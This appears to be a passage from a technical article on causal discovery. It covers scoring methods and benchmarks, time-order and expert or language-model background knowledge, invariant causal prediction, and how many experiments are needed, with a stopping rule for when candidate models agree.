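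Gamella and colleagues also used the machines to compare real and simulated data on a different task, in which a program had to find the formula for how much light passes through the two filters. On simulated data that followed the textbook law with Gaussian noise, the program found the right formula in every run. On measurements from the real tunnel, the formula it found depended on its random starting point, although all the formulas fitted about equally well.

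The chambers would be a good place to test predicted effect sizes, since anyone can set a control and measure the response. The causal discovery tests so far have scored only the graphs.

### Counting wrong effects instead of wrong arrows

Most benchmarks count wrong arrows, but some wrong arrows distort predicted effects far more than others. Peters and Bühlmann therefore proposed the *structural intervention distance*, which counts the ordered pairs of variables (X, Y) for which adjusting for X's direct causes in the estimated graph gives the wrong distribution of Y under interventions on X.

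Suppose the true graph is X → M → Y, and compare two estimates that each contain one mistake:

| Estimated graph | Wrong links | Wrong interventional distributions, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| X → M → Y with an extra arrow X → Y | 1 | 0 |
| X ← M → Y | 1 | 3 |

The extra arrow only adds X to the direct causes of Y. The analyst still adjusts correctly when estimating the effects of X and M, and concludes that Y affects neither. The reversed arrow leads the analyst to report that X has no effect on M or Y, when the true effects are 0.75 and 0.6. The analyst also reports that M has an effect of 0.48 on X, when it has none.

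This measure still requires a known graph, and Ni warns against applying it unchanged to systems with feedback or hidden variables. It also treats slightly wrong and badly wrong effects the same. Chevalley and colleagues' scores avoid these problems because they use measured interventions and give more weight to stronger effects. But they don't compare an effect's predicted size with its measured size either. None of the tests described here makes this comparison for a method that had to learn the graph from observational data.

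### The newest comparisons

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods under the same rules on 1,200 simulated systems, including 100 built from scientific formulas, and 13 real data sets with published graphs. All the data were standardised, so the methods could not use the variances as a clue. The control was a method that puts the variables in random order and regresses each on the earlier ones.

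Their main score, F1, combines the share of predicted arrows that are right with the share of true arrows that the method finds, and 1 is perfect. They also counted wrong links. For the systems built from formulas, with observational data only, some of the averages were:

| Method | F1 | Wrong links |
|---|---|---|
| FoundCause, a neural network trained on many causal systems | 0.52 | 33 |
| GIES | 0.47 | 37 |
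| LiNGAM | 0.24 | 35 |
| PC | 0.22 | 31 |
| Random-order regression | 0.20 | 108 |
| NOTEARS | 0.18 | 35 |

By F1, the control did about as well as LiNGAM, PC and NOTEARS. It made three times as many mistakes because it predicted far too many links, but the other methods didn't do well on that measure either. Each system has between 18 and 50 true links, so an empty graph, which makes one mistake per true link, would probably make about as many mistakes as PC. The comparison is a bit unfair to PC, since the scoring requires a direction for every link and the data often don't determine one. Ni argues for scoring such methods against the CPDAG instead.

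The methods that did best on simulated systems did not keep their lead on real data. FoundCause, a pretrained network, had the highest F1 on the 1,000 standard simulations (0.62) but scored only 0.21 on the real data sets, where two other pretrained networks, CDFM (0.39) and TabCausal (0.34), ranked first and second. Li and colleagues suggest that high scores on simulations may partly reflect how closely the test systems resemble those a network was trained on. Dhir and colleagues' network had the same weakness.

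*TabCausal* (2026) reports F1 and structural intervention distance on the same 13 data sets, and its own method had the highest F1. With only 13 data sets and large differences between them, small gaps in the averages mean little. Giving the networks some experimental data made a clearer difference. On the seven real systems that had such data, TabCausal and three other methods improved, but GIES barely changed.

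Even for the real data sets, the correct graph is uncertain. The graphs come from experts or earlier experiments, and nobody has confirmed that each is the only correct one. One of the 13 covers 11 signalling molecules in immune cells and was used in several earlier studies. When Meinshausen and colleagues applied invariant prediction to experiments on those molecules, they found 15 links. Other researchers had already reported 12 of these, and the other three were the reverse of known links, which suggests feedback. Meinshausen's group concluded that the accepted network is an incomplete description of the cell, so a method that scores low against it may sometimes be right.

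## What time order, changing conditions and a few experiments add

In the running example, an analyst who cannot tell whether the effect of X on Y is 0.6 or 0 can either assume more about the noise or learn a little more about the system. Many researchers prefer to learn more, because a fact such as "X happened first" is easier to defend than an assumption that two noise variances are equal. Some of these facts help much more than others.

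### Which came first

The CPDAG X — M — Y represents three graphs. Learning that M comes before Y rules out X ← M ← Y, but the other two graphs remain, so the list of possible effects is still {0.6, 0}. Learning that X comes before M is more informative because, as noted earlier, it also forces M → Y. Only the chain X → M → Y is then left, so the effect is 0.6.

To add a known arrow to any CPDAG, the analyst directs the matching undirected edge and applies Meek's four rules until nothing more changes. If the known arrow contradicts one already in the CPDAG, the procedure stops, which means that either the background knowledge or the estimated graph is wrong.

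The rules against cycles matter when lines form loops. *Interpreting and using CPDAGs with background knowledge* gives an example with variables A, B, C and D, where plain lines join every pair except A and C. This CPDAG stands for ten graphs, and learning that D causes B leaves five. B cannot influence D along the path B — C — D, even though its lines are still plain, because that would close a cycle with D → B. The local version of IDA, which uses only a variable's neighbours, does not rule out this cycle and can list effects that none of the five graphs implies. The paper's version checks every choice against all four rules.

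Time order avoids the complication. Bang and Didelez (2023), in *Do we become wiser with time?*, study knowledge that sorts the variables into *tiers*, where nothing in a later tier can influence anything in an earlier one. In studies that follow people for years, each round of measurement is a tier. Bang and Didelez prove that with tiers, the rule against new colliders is enough and the local version of IDA still works.

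They also show that information about early variables is more useful than information about late ones. In one of their examples, with seven variables and seven links, independences alone direct two links. Knowing that A and B come before the other five variables directs six. An order with four tiers that puts A, B and C together at the start is more detailed but directs only five. As with "X before M", an arrow near the start of a chain forces the directions of the links after it, while an arrow near the end doesn't force the direction of any link before it.

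One practical example is a simplified study of children's health. Knowing that the first round of measurements came before the second gives a direction to only two more links, and the links among the early-life factors stay undirected. If experts add that the mother's age comes before smoking in pregnancy, and smoking before everything else, every link gets a direction, even if nobody decides whether length of pregnancy comes before birth weight.

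Time order helps less in dense graphs. If every pair of variables is linked, the rule against new colliders never applies, and each fact about time directs only the links it concerns.

In sparse graphs, the CPDAG alone may identify more effects than the running example suggests. *Interpreting and using CPDAGs with background knowledge* also reports a simulation with 20,000 random graphs of 20 to 100 variables. Without any background knowledge, the true CPDAG identified about 90 percent of the effects by adjustment, and about 70 percent of those that were not zero. In the earlier count of all three-variable graphs, the CPDAG identified only six of 54 effects. The share is probably higher in larger graphs because they contain more colliders. But the simulation assumed that the analyst knew the correct CPDAG and that there were no hidden common causes.

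If something unmeasured may influence both X and M, knowing that X comes before M is no longer enough to conclude that the effect of X is 0.6. The usual solution is to assume that no hidden variable influences variables in two different tiers, an assumption Bang and Didelez describe as "often implausible".

### Asking experts and language models

Experts can supply an order when the dates do not. *Causal Order* (2023) argues for asking experts for a causal order rather than a graph, because the order does not depend on which other variables the study measured. Poor sleep comes before blood pressure in either case, but whether it affects blood pressure directly depends on whether the study also measured anxiety, which may carry the effect. If there are no hidden common causes, a correct order is also enough to estimate the effect of X, since one can adjust for everything that precedes X. The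 paper finds that errors in estimated effects are more closely related to mistakes in the order than to the number of wrong links in the graph.

Language models are trained on a lot of text about what causes what, so several groups have tried them as a cheap substitute for experts. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on six published causal graphs. They asked each model, for every ordered pair of variables, whether the first directly causes the second.

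| Relation in the published graph | Share of pairs where the model wrongly answered yes |
|---|---|
| The first influences the second only through other variables | 40.0% |
| The arrow runs the other way | 36.0% |
| Any other pair without an arrow | 28.2% |

In more than 80 percent of the errors in the first two rows, the model's stated confidence was 80 percent or higher. The models found between 43 and 83 percent of the true arrows, depending on the graph and model size. If a model outputs yes for 60 percent of true arrows and 36 percent of reversed ones, a yes multiplies the odds of that direction by only 1.7, which is much weaker evidence than a date. The models had at most 72 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

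The best results came from the smallest graph, which has seven variables, but Kumar and colleagues found signs that five of the models might already know it. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*. A method based on a language model scored 0.93 out of 1 on a textbook graph from the 1990s, but only 0.54 on a graph about Alzheimer's disease that appeared after the model's training data ended. The score rose to 0.67 when they gave the model's graph to the PC algorithm as a starting point, so the model's knowledge did add something to the data, at least on that graph.

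Once the two sources are mixed, nobody can tell what an arrow is based on. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) points out that it could reflect the data, common scientific opinion, the wording of the prompt or a hallucination. A model's answers are probably best kept separate, as a list of proposed directions for a person to check.

### Relations that survive a change of conditions

Records from two different periods or places can reveal causes even if nobody knows what differed between them. If a disturbance to the system does not change the equation for a target variable, the relation between the target and its direct causes stays the same, but its relations to other variables may change. Invariant causal prediction, the method that found strong effects in the yeast experiments, relies on this difference.

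Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this into a procedure:

1. Choose a target variable and divide the data by the conditions that produced them.
2. For every set of other variables, including the empty set, regress the target on the set and test whether the coefficients and the size of the errors are the same under all conditions.
3. Report the variables that belong to every set that passes.

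Suppose the true graph is the chain X → M → Y, and in a second period something raises the variance of X from 1 to 4. The equations for M and Y do not change.

| Target | Predictors | First period | Second period | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | None | Variance 1.56 | Variance 3.25 | No |
| M | X | Slope 0.75 | Slope 0.75 | Yes |
| M | Y | Slope 0.63 | Slope 0.84 | No |
| M | X and Y | Slopes 0.46 and 0.49 | Slopes 0.46 and 0.49 | Yes |
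| Y | None | Variance 2 | Variance 3.08 | No |
| Y | X | Slope 0.6 | Slope 0.6 | Yes |
| Y | M | Slope 0.8 | Slope 0.8 | Yes |
| Y | X and M | Slopes 0 and 0.8 | Slopes 0 and 0.8 | Yes |

With M as the target, both sets that pass contain X, so the method reports X as a direct cause of M. Together with the CPDAG, this result fixes the effect of X on Y at 0.6. With Y as the target, the sets that pass have no variable in common, so the method reports no causes, even though M causes Y. To get a better answer, the researcher would need conditions that disturb M in some way other than through X.

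With tests at the 5 percent level, there is at least a 95 percent probability that every variable the method returns is a direct cause of the target. This is because the set of true direct causes passes its test at least 95 percent of the time. Whenever it passes, a variable outside it cannot belong to every passing set, so the method does not return that variable. The argument does not assume faithfulness, so the guarantee holds even when effects cancel. But the guarantee does not limit how many real causes the method may leave out.

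With only one set of conditions, the answer is always empty because the empty set passes trivially. It also tends to be empty if the conditions barely differ. A researcher with a single sample can split it by a variable that the target cannot influence, such as something recorded earlier. Splitting at random does not help, because both parts have the same distribution.

In the method of Peters and colleagues, the change of conditions must not alter the target's own equation, but the researcher need not know which variables it did affect. It can be hard to be sure that the equation stayed the same. For example, a new hospital policy that changes who gets a drug may also change how nurses care for those patients, and then the true causes can fail the test. The main version of the method also assumes that no hidden variable influences both the target and its causes.

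Changing conditions can also sometimes make it possible to estimate an effect despite hidden causes. In the earlier example, X and Y had a correlation of 0.5, and the effect b of X on Y could be any number if a hidden cause was strong enough. Suppose that in a second period an outside disturbance, unrelated to the hidden cause, adds 2 to the variance of X and does not affect Y directly. The covariance of X and Y then rises by 2b, because the hidden cause contributes the same amount in both periods. If the covariance goes from 0.5 to 0.9, b is 0.2.

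Ni describes a method, BACKSHIFT, that does this subtraction for many variables at once, even when the disturbances affect several of them. It needs conditions that differ in enough ways, and it assumes that all the effects and the influence of the hidden causes stay the same across conditions. An analyst who accepts that assumption doesn't have to guess how strong the hidden causes are, as they would in a sensitivity analysis.

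### One experiment on the right variable

Experiments are usually more informative than a change that nobody controlled, but the choice of variable matters. In the running example, the three graphs predict these responses:

| Variable randomised | If X → M → Y | If X ← M → Y | If X ← M ← Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | M and Y respond | Nothing responds | Nothing responds |
| M | Y responds | X and Y respond | X responds |
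| Y | Nothing responds | Nothing responds | M and X respond |

Randomising X measures its effect on Y directly. Randomising Y may leave two possible values for that effect, 0.6 and 0. Randomising M distinguishes all three graphs. If Y responds and X does not, the chain is the true graph, and the ordinary regression of Y on X gives the effect, 0.6. A researcher can therefore learn the effect of X without changing X, which helps if X is expensive or unethical to change.

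That shortcut assumes no hidden common causes. In the earlier model, an unmeasured H influences X and M, and X influences nothing. Randomising M in that model also changes Y but not X, so the researcher would conclude that the effect of X is 0.6 when it is 0. Randomising X would give the right answer in both models.

Hauser and Bühlmann's *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (2012) gives a general criterion for which graphs a set of experiments can tell apart. Two graphs are *interventionally equivalent* if they can produce the same collection of distributions, one for each experiment. This is true exactly when the graphs meet two conditions. They must have the same links and the same colliders, as for ordinary equivalence, and for each experiment, deleting all arrows into the randomised variables must leave the same links in both graphs.

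Randomising M leaves only the link between M and Y in the chain, only the link between X and M in the reverse chain, and both links in the fork, so no two of the graphs are equivalent. Randomising X leaves only the link between M and Y in both the fork and the reverse chain, so those two remain equivalent.

The test requires that each variable is not intervened on in at least one experiment or in the observational data. If a researcher's only data on two variables come from an experiment that randomised the first, and they show no association, then the first does not influence the second. The second might still influence the first, because randomising the first removes any arrow from the second to it.

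Hauser and Bühlmann (2015), in *Jointly interventional and observational data*, add that even one case per experiment can be useful. The experiments share the same graph and coefficients, so one can fit all the data together. This narrows the class of possible graphs, which gives tighter bounds on effects. These results assume no feedback and no hidden common causes.

### How many experiments it takes

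*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) shows that N − 1 experiments are enough to find the whole graph on any N variables if each experiment randomises one variable. Fewer are not always enough, even if the researcher chooses each experiment after seeing the results so far. The worst case occurs when every pair of variables is linked and the researcher happens to start with the last variable in the causal order, because randomising it changes no other variable.

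Randomising many variables at once takes far fewer experiments. To settle the relation between two variables, a researcher needs an experiment that randomises exactly one of them, plus either data in which neither is randomised or an experiment that randomises only the other. With eight variables, the researcher can number them from 0 to 7 in binary and run three experiments, each randomising the variables that have a 1 in a different position. Any two numbers differ in some position, so every pair gets an experiment that randomises only one of the two. Variable 7 (111 in binary) is randomised every time, so a fourth round without any intervention is needed to see what influences it.

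In general log₂(N) + 1 rounds are enough, rounded down if N is not a power of 2. For 64 variables:

| Variables randomised at once | Experiments needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63 |
| Up to 8 | 19 |
| Any number | 7 |

These counts assume no hidden common causes, no feedback, and samples so large that every independence is known exactly. A real study would need repeated experiments to detect weak effects. Typical graphs are easier than the worst case. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) studies experiments on randomly chosen variables and allows hidden common causes. The expected share of arrows with the wrong direction shrinks in proportion to 1/N in dense random graphs, but the paper's bound on that share does not shrink in sparse ones. Its main assumption is that changing a variable always noticeably shifts everything it influences, which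 resembles strong faithfulness.

### Stopping when the surviving models agree

Estimating one effect rarely requires knowing the whole graph. Suppose an agency can change only X, and when it randomises X, neither M nor Y responds. The fork and the reverse chain are both still possible, but in both of them changing X has no effect on M or Y, so further experiments on M would give the agency no information it can use.

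Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, give a rule for when to stop experimenting. They start with all the candidate models that fit the observational data. At each step they perform a permitted intervention on the real system, choosing one on which at least two of the remaining models disagree, and discard the models that predicted the wrong result. They stop when the remaining models agree on every intervention below a chosen cost.

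If the true model was among the candidates, it remains at the end, because no correct result can eliminate it. Every remaining model therefore agrees with it on all interventions within the cost limit, including those that nobody performed. The researchers can tell when to stop without knowing which model is true. The proof assumes that each intervention gives an exact answer, but a real trial of X would give an estimate with sampling error.

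They tested the rule on neural networks that read three-digit numbers in coloured ink. In the training images, the ink colour corresponded to the size of the digit, so a network could get every answer right from the colour alone. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers did not match the digits' shapes in 26 percent of cases. Finding out what a network was responding to took an average of 13.6 edits per image. The resulting predictions held for every permitted edit as long as the true model was among the candidates.

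When it was not, the guarantee could fail without any sign. In one test, the networks bypassed an internal unit that all the candidate models relied on. Khanzadeh and colleagues then tried 20 extra random interventions on each case, which exposed 69 percent of the invalid guarantees and missed the rest. The same could happen in the running example if the analyst considers only the three graphs but the true model includes the hidden cause H. After M is randomised, only the chain survives, and the rule would wrongly certify an effect of 0.6 until somebody randomised X.
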